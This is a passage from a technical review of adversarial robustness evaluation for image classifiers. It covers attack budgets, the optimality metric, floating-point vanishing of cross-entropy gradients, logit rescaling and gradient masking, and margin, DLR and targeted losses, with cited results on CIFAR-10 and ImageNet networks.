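Ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets 200 queries, or about 100 steps. The benchmark therefore measures APGD at its usual budget of 100 steps, repeated across radii, and does not show what 1,000 steps at a single radius would achieve.

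To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues draw its robustness curve, which plots the accuracy that the attack leaves at each radius. They also draw a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The score, called optimality, compares the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{a\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{a\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

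Here $a$ is the clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $A$ is the area under a curve up to that radius. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 100%. Suppose the clean accuracy is 90%, the reference curve reaches zero at 20/255, and the areas are 6.6 for the attack and 6 for the reference, with the radius in units of 1/255. The optimality is (18 − 6.6)/(18 − 6), or 95%. The attack overstates accuracy by an average of 0.6/20, or 3 percentage points, over this range of radii. The reference is only the best result of the tested attacks, so smaller adversarial perturbations may exist even if an attack scores 100%.

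APGD and its targeted version, which aims at several classes in turn, placed in the top five for each of the three norms they support:

| Norm and dataset | Best attack | APGD | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, CIFAR-10 | PDPGD | 2nd, 90.9% | 4th, 85.4% |
| l1, ImageNet | APGD | 1st, 98% | 3rd, 94.8% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | DDN | 2nd, 92.9% | 3rd, 92.2% |
| l2, ImageNet | DDN | 5th, 95.9% | 2nd, 98.1% |
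| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD | 2nd, 97.5% | 1st, 97.6% |
| l-infinity, ImageNet | Targeted APGD | 5th, 97% | 1st, 99.2% |

PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks that adjust the size of the perturbation as they run. APGD keeps up with them even though it has to restart at every radius. It is less clear whether its step rule explains this. The basic iterative method, which uses a fixed step, scored 94.6% in l-infinity on CIFAR-10, three points behind APGD. On ImageNet it scored 98%, one point ahead of untargeted APGD.

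The differences between implementations of the same attack were much larger. For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the library's default of five random starts at every radius, where the original makes one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up the queries before the attack has tried the smaller radii. Five 100-step runs at a single radius would use 1,000 queries, half the limit.

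On ImageNet, the original code was weaker than the version in Adversarial Library, which two of the benchmark's authors wrote. The original scored 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l-infinity, against 95.9% and 97% for the library version. (The table above gives the better version.) Cinà and colleagues note that the visible difference is the loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and DLR in the library. If the loss is the cause, it changed the result by almost 60 points at the same query limit, far more than any change of budget discussed here.

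In l2, the benchmark's records for the Torchattacks version of APGD list one forward pass and no backward pass on each of four CIFAR-10 networks, so the attack apparently never took a step. Cinà and colleagues still list optimality scores between 56% and 66% for these runs, which is hard to explain because the metric gives 0 to an attack that breaks nothing. In l-infinity, with one image per batch, the Torchattacks version performed about as well as the original.

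### From 4,000 to 12,000 queries

Scionis and colleagues used the same optimality score to study sets of attacks that share a larger budget. They adapted APGD to search for the smallest perturbation in one run, shrinking the radius after each success and growing it after each failure. They pooled this version with several other minimum-norm attacks and let each run use up to 1,000 queries. For each norm, they then built an ensemble by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever run raised the average optimality most per added query. They recorded the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

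The ensembles were chosen on 17 networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table below gives the mean optimality on those 13 networks. The last two columns give the average drop in robust accuracy at the reference radii, calculated from the results for each network.

| Norm | Optimality at 4,000 | Optimality at 12,000 | Drop in robust accuracy, 4,000 to 8,000 | Drop, 8,000 to 12,000 |
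|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| l2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| l-infinity | 99.29% | 99.57% | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |

Scionis and colleagues report optimality gains of 1.12 points in l1, 0.73 in l2 and 0.28 in l-infinity, where points are units of the index, not of robust accuracy. In l-infinity, tripling the budget lowered robust accuracy by about 0.1 points on average, or one image in 1,000. In l1, the average drop was 1.5 points, and one ImageNet network's robust accuracy fell from 35.2% to 32.0%. Scionis and colleagues suggest that l-infinity attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have worked on that norm the most.

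The ensembles also indicate which uses of extra queries were most effective. In l-infinity, when the budget rose from 4,000 to 8,000 queries, 3,800 of the added queries went to restarts of the adapted APGD and 200 to a longer run of another attack. The first run of APGD with each loss never received more than 700 queries, or 350 steps, although 1,000 were available. In l2, more than half of the added queries went to targeted runs. In l1, the first APGD runs used their full 1,000 queries in ensembles of every size, and most of the later queries again went to restarts. For l-infinity at least, an evaluator who has already run a few hundred steps will probably gain more from a new starting point than from a longer run.

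A larger budget can also change which evaluation looks stronger. For one CIFAR-10 network in l1, AutoAttack left 5.3% robust accuracy, while the ensemble left 7.0% with 4,000 queries, 4.9% with 8,000, and 4.4% with 12,000. The ranking of the networks was more stable. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ensembles ordered the networks identically at all three budgets.

### Checking whether the budget was enough

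A simple convergence test is to double the budget until robust accuracy stops falling. Suppose a 100-step run of APGD leaves 520 of 1,000 images correctly classified. A new 200-step run breaks nine more, a 400-step run breaks another two, and an 800-step run breaks none, so robust accuracy settles at 509 images, or 50.9%. The evaluator keeps every success from the shorter runs, but each run has to start from scratch because APGD's step-size schedule depends on the full budget. An image that survives all four runs takes 3,000 queries.

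It helps to fix the stopping rule in advance, such as stopping when doubling the iterations breaks fewer than one more image in 1,000. Sampling error doesn't affect this decision, because each newly broken image lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested.

More queries can only lower the measured upper bound on a network's robustness, so an evaluation with few queries is sometimes enough to reject a network. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which a candidate's robustness curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries cannot lift the candidate above that curve, so the comparison is sound for ranking the networks under a fixed evaluation protocol. It is weaker evidence about their true robustness, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it more than the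 candidate's. Scionis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the candidate is less robust at every radius.

The loss curve from a single run needs no extra computation, but it shows too little about robustness to replace the doubling test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded the loss at every step of a 20-step PGD attack on two small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One network had been trained against perturbations at a radius of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Both loss curves levelled off before the last step, at 0.388 and 0.440. Yet when the attack's radius was 0.2, the first network kept 8.35% accuracy and the second kept 68.24%.

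This contrast is less surprising given that the loss curves come from attacks at a radius of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points, so similar losses would be expected. The experiment still shows that a flat loss curve at one radius cannot be used to predict what happens at another. It does not test whether a flat curve can reveal a failed attack.

In the study, the step at which each image first failed was more informative. Most of the ordinary network's failures came on the first step, while those of the network trained at 0.1 were spread over the run. In PGD, a cluster of failures in the last few steps would suggest that the run was too short. Such a cluster is harder to interpret in APGD, because the smallest steps always come at the end and may make a few borderline images fail whatever the iteration budget.

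A more basic limit of the doubling test is that the curve goes flat both when the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples there are and when it is stuck. An attack whose gradient is exactly zero gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000. Milder cases occur on ordinary robust networks. On one CIFAR-10 network in l-infinity, the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues left robust accuracy at 51.6%, 51.5% and 51.5% at their three budgets, which looks like convergence, but AutoAttack lowered it to 51.0%. The ensembles had to search for the smallest perturbation of each image, while AutoAttack could use all its queries at the one radius being evaluated.

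The gap can be far wider when a network's design makes its gradients unhelpful to an attack. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% with a 100-step run of APGD on cross-entropy. Square Attack uses no gradients; it changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It lowered robust accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries, and to 8.0% on 500 of the images when Croce and Hein gave it ten restarts of up to 10,000 queries each.

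## Why cross-entropy loss can overstate robustness

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be exactly zero on a network that is easy to fool. Even when the gradient is usable, an attack that follows it does not always produce a wrong label.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term has the gradient $-\nabla_x z_y$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second is the sum of all $e^{z_i} \nabla_x z_i$ divided by $\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $\sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i$. Grouping the terms for the true class gives

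$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i \;-\; (1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y$$

The sum raises the logits of the rivals, and the last term lowers the logit of the true class. Because the probabilities add up to 1, $1 - p_y$ equals the total probability of the rivals, so the same gradient is also

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is a weighted sum of directions, one per wrong class. Each direction closes the gap between that class's logit and the true class's logit, and its weight is the probability of that class. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for frog, the weights are 0.24 and 0.09. If the classifier were 99.99% sure of cat, the two weights would add up to 0.0001. As the true class's probability $p_y$ approaches 1,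 the gradient shrinks towards zero, even if the logits still respond strongly to the pixels.

An l-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry in its step, so small entries do not weaken it by themselves. But if an entry is so small that the computer stores it as exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel does not move.

### Ten classes in 32-bit arithmetic

Most networks run in 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before it takes exponentials, to avoid overflow. For a correctly classified image, the true class then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and a rival whose logit is lower by a gap of $\Delta$ contributes $e^{-\Delta}$. With ten classes and all nine rivals at the same gap, the results are:

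| Gap | Probability of each rival, as computed | Exact value of $1 - p_y$ | Computed value of $1 - p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| 60 | $8.8 \times 10^{-27}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-26}$ | 0 |
| 105 | 0 | $2.3 \times 10^{-45}$ | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the sum is $1 + 1.9 \times 10^{-8}$. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about $1 + 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the sum rounds to 1, $p_y$ is computed as exactly 1, and the true-class term becomes zero. The rivals' terms stay nonzero because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1. The smallest positive one is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. At gaps above about 104, $e^{-\Delta}$ is that small, so the entire gradient becomes zero.

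Between these two limits, the computed gradient is nonzero but can have the wrong sign. Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit raises every rival's logit by 1 and the true class's logit by 3. The exact gradient is $1.9 \times 10^{-8} \times (1 - 3)$, which is negative, so the attack should lower the pixel. The computed gradient omits the true-class term, leaving $1.9 \times 10^{-8} \times 1$, so the attack raises the pixel and makes the classifier more confident.

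APGD has a further problem in this range because the computed loss is also $-\log 1 = 0$. If the gap falls from 60 to 30 over the first 22 steps, the loss is still zero at every step. APGD therefore counts no increases in the loss, so at the first checkpoint it halves the step size and returns to its best stored point, which is still the starting point, losing progress that plain PGD would keep.

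An l2 step divides the gradient by its norm, and computing the norm requires squaring the gradient's entries. Squares of numbers below about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ round to zero. If the logits' gradients have entries of around 1, a straightforward implementation can compute a norm of zero at logit gaps above about 52, half the limit for a sign step.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives limits of 16.64 for half precision (16 bits), 103.28 for single and 744.44 for double (64 bits). These limits come from the smallest positive number each format can store, and rounding to the nearest number raises the single-precision limit to about 104. An evaluator who switches to half precision to save time can therefore lose the gradient on images where single precision would preserve it.

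### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier gives every image the same label and its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the gaps between logits grow by the same factor. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 400, 200 and 0, the gap between the top two grows from 1 to 200, and the cross-entropy gradient that an attack would use rounds to zero in single precision.

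This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. It can be unintentional, since training alone can produce very large logits. An attacker who knows the network can undo the effect by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each scale, they ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy with an l-infinity radius of 0.031 and 1,000 test images. They also counted the zeros in the gradients of correctly classified images. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Rescaling alone restored the gradients and lowered the measured robust accuracy to a much more realistic level.

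This network's logit gaps explain why a large divisor may be necessary. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest logits for its CIFAR-10 images and found values in the thousands, ranging up to about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 5,000 by 10 gives 500, which is still far above the limit of 104. Dividing by 100 gives 50, at which the rivals' terms are nonzero but the true-class term still rounds to zero. Dividing by 1,000 gives 5, at which the whole gradient is usable. Double precision would not have helped with the original logits, because its limit is about 744.

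Yu and Xu also turned rescaling into a loss function, which they call MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"). At every step, it divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest and then computes cross-entropy as usual:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_2}$ are the largest and second-largest logits, and $T$ is about 1. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. On the Atzmon network, 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size left 79.12% robust accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.06% with MIFPE. Even a single FGSM step with the rescaled loss left only 49.76%. (The caption to the FGSM result names the TRADES network, but the other values in the same table match Atzmon's.)

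Logit scale also affects the measured robustness of much less extreme networks. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training* (GAIRAT) is a defence that gives some training images more weight in the loss than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tested it with a PGD attack that multiplies the logits by a positive constant. Measured accuracy fell from 55% to 44% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

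### When the loss rises but the label stays right

Cross-entropy can also fail without any numerical problem. Its gradient combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the combined direction may point away from the one class that the attack could reach.

Suppose there are three classes, and the true class's logit is 0.2 above class A's and 1 above class B's. Only one pixel affects the logits, and the attack may change it by up to 0.25 in either direction. For each unit the pixel rises, A's logit gains 1 relative to the true class's, and B's loses 3. Raising the pixel by 0.25 makes A overtake the true class. Lowering it by 0.25 shrinks B's gap from 1 to 0.25 but does not change the label.

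The probabilities of A and B are 0.37 and 0.17, so the gradient is $0.37 \times 1 - 0.17 \times 3 = -0.13$, and the attack lowers the pixel value. The loss rises from 0.78 to 0.88, but the image is still classified correctly. The loss at the adversarial example on the other side is only 0.80, so even a perfect search for the highest loss would end on a correctly classified image. A restart can still help, because from any starting point above about +0.075 the gradient is positive and leads to the adversarial example. About a third of uniformly random starting points are in this range.

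The scale of the logits affects how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. If all the logits in this example are multiplied by ten, the gaps become 2 and 10 and A's probability is thousands of times B's, so the attack raises the pixel from the original image and succeeds. If they are multiplied by a thousand instead, the gaps become 200 and 1,000, and the gradient is zero. Very small logits make all the probabilities nearly equal, so the nearest wrong class counts about as much as the farthest.

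Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found problems with both very small and very large logits among 19 CIFAR-10 networks. One network, by Jin and Rinard, had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Its robust accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy was 52.34%. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the logits to a fixed range, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 18.29%, and further changes to the loss reduced it to 7.54%.

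Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little from one iteration to the next when the logits are very small. This explanation seems incomplete, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. The small changes could still matter for APGD's step-size rule, which compares loss values that may differ only in their last digits. The nearly equal weights on all the wrong classes probably contribute too.

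### The gaps in the 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein's evaluation of 49 deterministic networks shows how often these failures matter. They attacked each network with APGD on cross-entropy and with targeted APGD on the DLR loss, a ratio of logit gaps that does not change when all logits are multiplied by a constant. The five CIFAR-10 networks below, from Mądry et al., Pang et al., Atzmon et al., Ding et al., and Zhang and Xu, show the range of results. All the attacks are in l-infinity.

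| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD on DLR, untargeted | APGD on DLR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Ding | 84.36% | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% |
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

When attacked with cross-entropy alone, Pang's network looks by far the most robust of the five, but it has no robustness at all. Atzmon's looks almost immune to attack. Both overestimates come mainly from the loss, since the untargeted DLR attack already removes most of them. Croce and Hein traced the problem to zero gradients for Atzmon's network but did not examine the cause for Pang's, so the large overestimate there doesn't prove that zero gradients are responsible.

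Switching the loss made almost no difference on Ding's network, where the whole improvement came from targeting particular classes. On Mądry's network, untargeted DLR was weaker than cross-entropy, even with five restarts. An evaluator who tested only that network would have had little reason to distrust cross-entropy.

Across all 49 networks, the median gap in robust accuracy between APGD on cross-entropy and targeted APGD on DLR was 2.65 percentage points. The gap exceeded 10 points on nine networks. Cross-entropy gave the lower robust accuracy on only one, an MNIST network by Ding and colleagues, at 94.58% against 94.62%. The targeted attack had nine runs per image, which accounts for some of the smaller gaps but cannot explain the largest ones, because extra cross-entropy runs would also fail where the gradient is zero.

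Replacing cross-entropy is often enough to expose a network whose gradients are zero. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, uses a simple difference of logits instead, and PGD then reduces the example network's robust accuracy to 0.00. Changing the loss does not solve the problem when the gradients are unhelpful for other reasons. On Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output has abrupt jumps, targeted DLR still left robust accuracy at 32.34%, about four times the figure Square Attack later reached on a subset of the images. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added trainable front end that resisted both standard PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and attributes this resistance to gradient masking as well.

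### Are rounding errors to blame on ordinary networks?

Rescaling also lowers the measured robust accuracy of networks whose gaps are far below the limit of 104. On the TRADES network for CIFAR-10, where the gaps do not exceed about 10, Yu and Xu measured 55.21% with cross-entropy and 53.22% with MIFPE. On another network by Pang and colleagues, trained with hypersphere embedding, the gaps are below 1, and robust accuracy was 61.43% with cross-entropy and 53.85% with MIFPE.

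Yu and Xu attribute these differences to rounding errors in the gradient. They calculated the relative error for a two-class problem in half precision at different scales and found that it was smallest when the scaled gap $T$ was about 1. PGD with a fixed $T$ was also most effective around that value. They then examined TRADES images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring other class shrank quickly in the first few steps and then stayed slightly above zero, whereas with MIFPE it kept shrinking until the label changed.

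Yu and Xu's own test of different precisions casts doubt on this explanation. On the TRADES network, ordinary PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in half, single and double precision, and the best scale was similar in all three. Double precision reduces relative rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million compared with single, so if those errors were weakening the attack, it should have become noticeably stronger. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical remedy. A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes the weights on the wrong classes, as in the one-pixel example, and this effect is the same at every precision.

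Another of their experiments has a similar ambiguity. They raised the scale until only a chosen number of logits still contributed to the gradient, and found that the attack was stronger when more logits contributed. They take this as evidence against losses that use only two or three logits. But keeping fewer logits required a larger scale, which also changed the relative weights of the remaining logits.

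Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed value $T = 1$ with one that the attack recalculates at every step. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, they choose the scale that maximises the weight on the direction towards the strongest rival. With two classes, this means maximising $T/(1 + e^T)$, which gives $T \approx 1.28$. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits. They derive separate rules for images that are already misclassified and for targeted attacks.

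The theory assumes that the largest rounding error has a fixed size, such as $2^{-23}$ in single precision, so a larger gradient always has a smaller relative error. But in floating-point arithmetic, the rounding error shrinks with the number, except near the smallest number the format can store. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the rounding errors in an attack at moderate gaps.

In practice the new rule changed little. Atzmon's network kept 40.12% robust accuracy under the new rule and 40.15% under MIFPE in the same set-up. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested in l-infinity, the improvement was at most 0.19 points, and on both ImageNet networks the result was slightly worse. Yu and colleagues call the gains over MIFPE modest. Some large errors also remain after rescaling. On one CIFAR-10 network by Ding and colleagues, the new loss gave a robust accuracy of 47.05%, while the benchmark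 figure from a set of several attacks was 39.76%.

### Why AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy

Despite these failures, Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy as one of the two losses in AutoAttack, partly because it works well on randomised defences. These add a random component to the classifier, so the same image can get different labels on different passes. An image that has barely crossed into a wrong class may be classified correctly the next time. Raising cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class, and the attack keeps doing this after the label first changes, so the final image is more likely to stay misclassified on later passes.

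Croce and Hein tested six randomised CIFAR-10 networks, three of them at two radii. For most attacks, they averaged 20 gradient computations at each step to reduce noise, and they measured accuracy over five passes. APGD on cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all nine evaluations. Its margin over untargeted DLR ranged from about half a point (48.81% accuracy against 49.37%) to more than five points (7.19% against 12.63%).

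The nine results are not independent, because three of the networks are versions of the same model, JEM. Croce and Hein attacked only one version and reused its adversarial examples on the other two. That leaves five separate comparisons, all favouring cross-entropy. None used the targeted DLR attack, which had done much better on the deterministic networks.

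## Margin-based losses and targeted attacks

Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, and those weights can vanish or pull the attack towards a class it cannot reach. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2017, puts all the weight on the strongest rival instead:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This loss is negative when the label is right and positive when it is wrong. If the allowed set contains an adversarial example, the highest margin loss in the set is positive, so a perfect search would find a misclassified input. Cross-entropy lacks this property. In the earlier one-pixel example, its maximum was at a correctly classified image, whereas an attack on the margin loss would move from the original image towards class A and succeed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a similar case in two dimensions,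 with the input at (0, −1) and a radius of 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which leaves the input correctly classified. A margin-based attack called BETA finds a perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57), which causes a misclassification.

The margin loss does depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another gap between logits:

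$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. For a correctly classified image, the loss is minus the true class's lead over the runner-up, divided by its lead over the third class, so it lies between −1 and 0. A targeted version aims at one wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x, y, t) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

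Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for frog and 0 for ship. The table gives each loss for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by ten.

| Loss | Logits 4, 3, 2, 0 | Logits 40, 30, 20, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.000045 |
| Margin | −1 | −10 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, aimed at frog | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Only the two DLR losses are scale-invariant, but rescaling the logits affects the margin loss much less than cross-entropy. An l-infinity APGD run uses the sign of the gradient and the number of steps on which the loss rises. Multiplying the margin loss by a positive constant changes neither, unless the constant is extreme enough to cause overflow or round the gradient to zero.

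### Why the number of classes matters

DLR needs a third logit for its denominator, so it does not work on a two-class problem. No other loss that is unchanged by shifting or rescaling the logits would work there either. With two logits, shift invariance means the loss can depend only on their difference, and scale invariance means it can depend only on the sign of that difference. The loss therefore stays constant until the predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero.

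Targeted DLR needs a fourth logit for a similar reason. With the untargeted denominator, an attack on the third-ranked class would have a numerator equal to the negative of the denominator, so the loss would be −1 regardless of the pixel values. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator avoids this.

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, write $b$ for the true class's lead over the third class and $r$ for its lead over the runner-up divided by $b$. The gradient is

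$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{b}\Big[\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (1 - r)\,\nabla_x z_y - r\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}\Big]$$

An attack on DLR therefore raises the runner-up and lowers both the true class and the third class. In the cat example, $r$ is 0.5, so the downward push is split equally between cat and frog. If the logits were 5 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0 for frog, $r$ would be 0.98, and nearly all of the downward push would go to frog. Near the decision boundary, $r$ is close to 0 and DLR behaves much like the margin loss. When the model starts out confident, however, the first steps of the attack mainly separate two losing classes.

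### The loss against the optimiser

Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, using each of the three untargeted losses with 100 iterations and five restarts. The PGD row below uses momentum and a step size of a quarter of the radius, the setting that most often gave the lowest result.

| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
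| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. By this measure, the choice of loss matters several times as much as the choice of optimiser.

However, a few broken defences produce most of that difference. With PGD, the network by Pang and colleagues that had no robustness accounts for 45% of the gap between cross-entropy and DLR, and four networks together account for 82%. On the other 39 networks, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowers robust accuracy by only 0.85 points on average, about as much as switching from PGD to APGD does with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than DLR on 25 of the 43 networks, and on the median network it was 0.2 points lower.

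Results for six of the CIFAR-10 networks, again from PGD, show the pattern:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, no adversarial training | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| Atzmon | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 54.03% | 54.16% |
| Mądry | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Alayrac | 60.58% | 61.61% | 63.00% |

The margin loss did better than DLR on 37 of the 43 networks, tied on one and did worse on five. The averages are nearly equal because most of its gains were small and its worst result, on the network by Wang and Zhang, was 17 points behind DLR. Scale does not explain that result, since the margin loss was ten points better than DLR on Atzmon's network, which has logit gaps in the thousands. On Wang and Zhang's network, PGD did best with its largest step size, whichever loss it used, which suggests that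 the gradients were misleading in some other way.

Croce and Hein compared the best result each loss achieved across all versions of PGD and APGD. The margin loss was as much as 21 points worse than DLR on one network and never more than 5 points better on any. They preferred DLR because its failures were less severe. DLR is a sensible choice for a fixed test that has to work on unfamiliar defences, but the margin loss usually gives a slightly tighter bound for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

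### One run per wrong class

An untargeted attack on the margin or DLR loss pushes toward the class that currently has the highest logit other than the true class, but the attack cannot always make the model predict that class. Suppose the true class's logit is 0.2 above class A's and 1 above class B's, and the attack may change a single pixel by up to 0.25 in either direction. Raising the pixel closes A's gap at a rate of 0.5 per unit, so 0.075 of the gap remains at the limit. Lowering it closes B's gap at a rate of 5 per unit, so B overtakes the true class once the pixel is lowered by more than 0.2.

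From the original image, the untargeted attack follows A, raises the pixel and gets stuck. It reaches B only if the pixel starts below about −0.145, where B is already the strongest rival. That holds for 21% of uniformly random starting points, so five restarts would succeed 69% of the time. A single run aimed at B succeeds from any starting point. Cross-entropy would also succeed here, because B's steep response outweighs its lower probability. Restarts are probably even less useful on real images, because random noise over thousands of pixel values seldom moves far in any useful direction.

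*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) presents the MultiTargeted attack, which maximises $z_t - z_y$ for each wrong class $t$ in turn. It divides the restarts among the classes, so the total number of runs stays the same. In two constructed examples, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. MultiTargeted always succeeds in the first.

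On actual images, untargeted attacks cause misclassifications concentrated in a few pairs of classes. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the results of untargeted APGD with the DLR loss over the CIFAR-10 networks they studied. Out of roughly 1,000 cat images, the attack caused an average of 243 to be classified as dogs and 164 as frogs, but only 8 as cars. On the network by Ding and colleagues, the attack never produced a car or truck prediction.

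Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, with five restarts, against nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the targeted runs covered all of them. The targeted runs gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was between 1 and 3.5 percentage points for 16 of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, and more than 11 points for three.

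Untargeted APGD had fewer runs than the targeted attack, but more runs would not have closed the gap. Schwinn and colleagues ran it on the DLR loss five times for 200 steps each, slightly more steps in total than the 900 of the nine targeted runs. On Ding's network, this lowered robust accuracy from 51.29% to 50.19%, while Croce and Hein's targeted runs lowered it to 41.74%.

MNIST is an exception, as untargeted DLR with five restarts did better on six of the nine networks, by up to 1.41 points. The radius of 0.3 is nearly a third of the pixel range, so random starts differ much more than on CIFAR-10, which may make restarts more useful.

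Targeting every wrong class takes too many queries when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at 200 queries per run, targeting all 999 wrong classes would take about 200,000 queries per image. Targeting nine takes 1,800 queries but leaves 990 wrong classes untargeted. On the ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's l-infinity comparison, targeting nine classes still lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%.

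### Switching losses within a run

Changing the loss partway through a run adds no computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) divided PGD runs into stages with different losses. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with the single losses, and combining it with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

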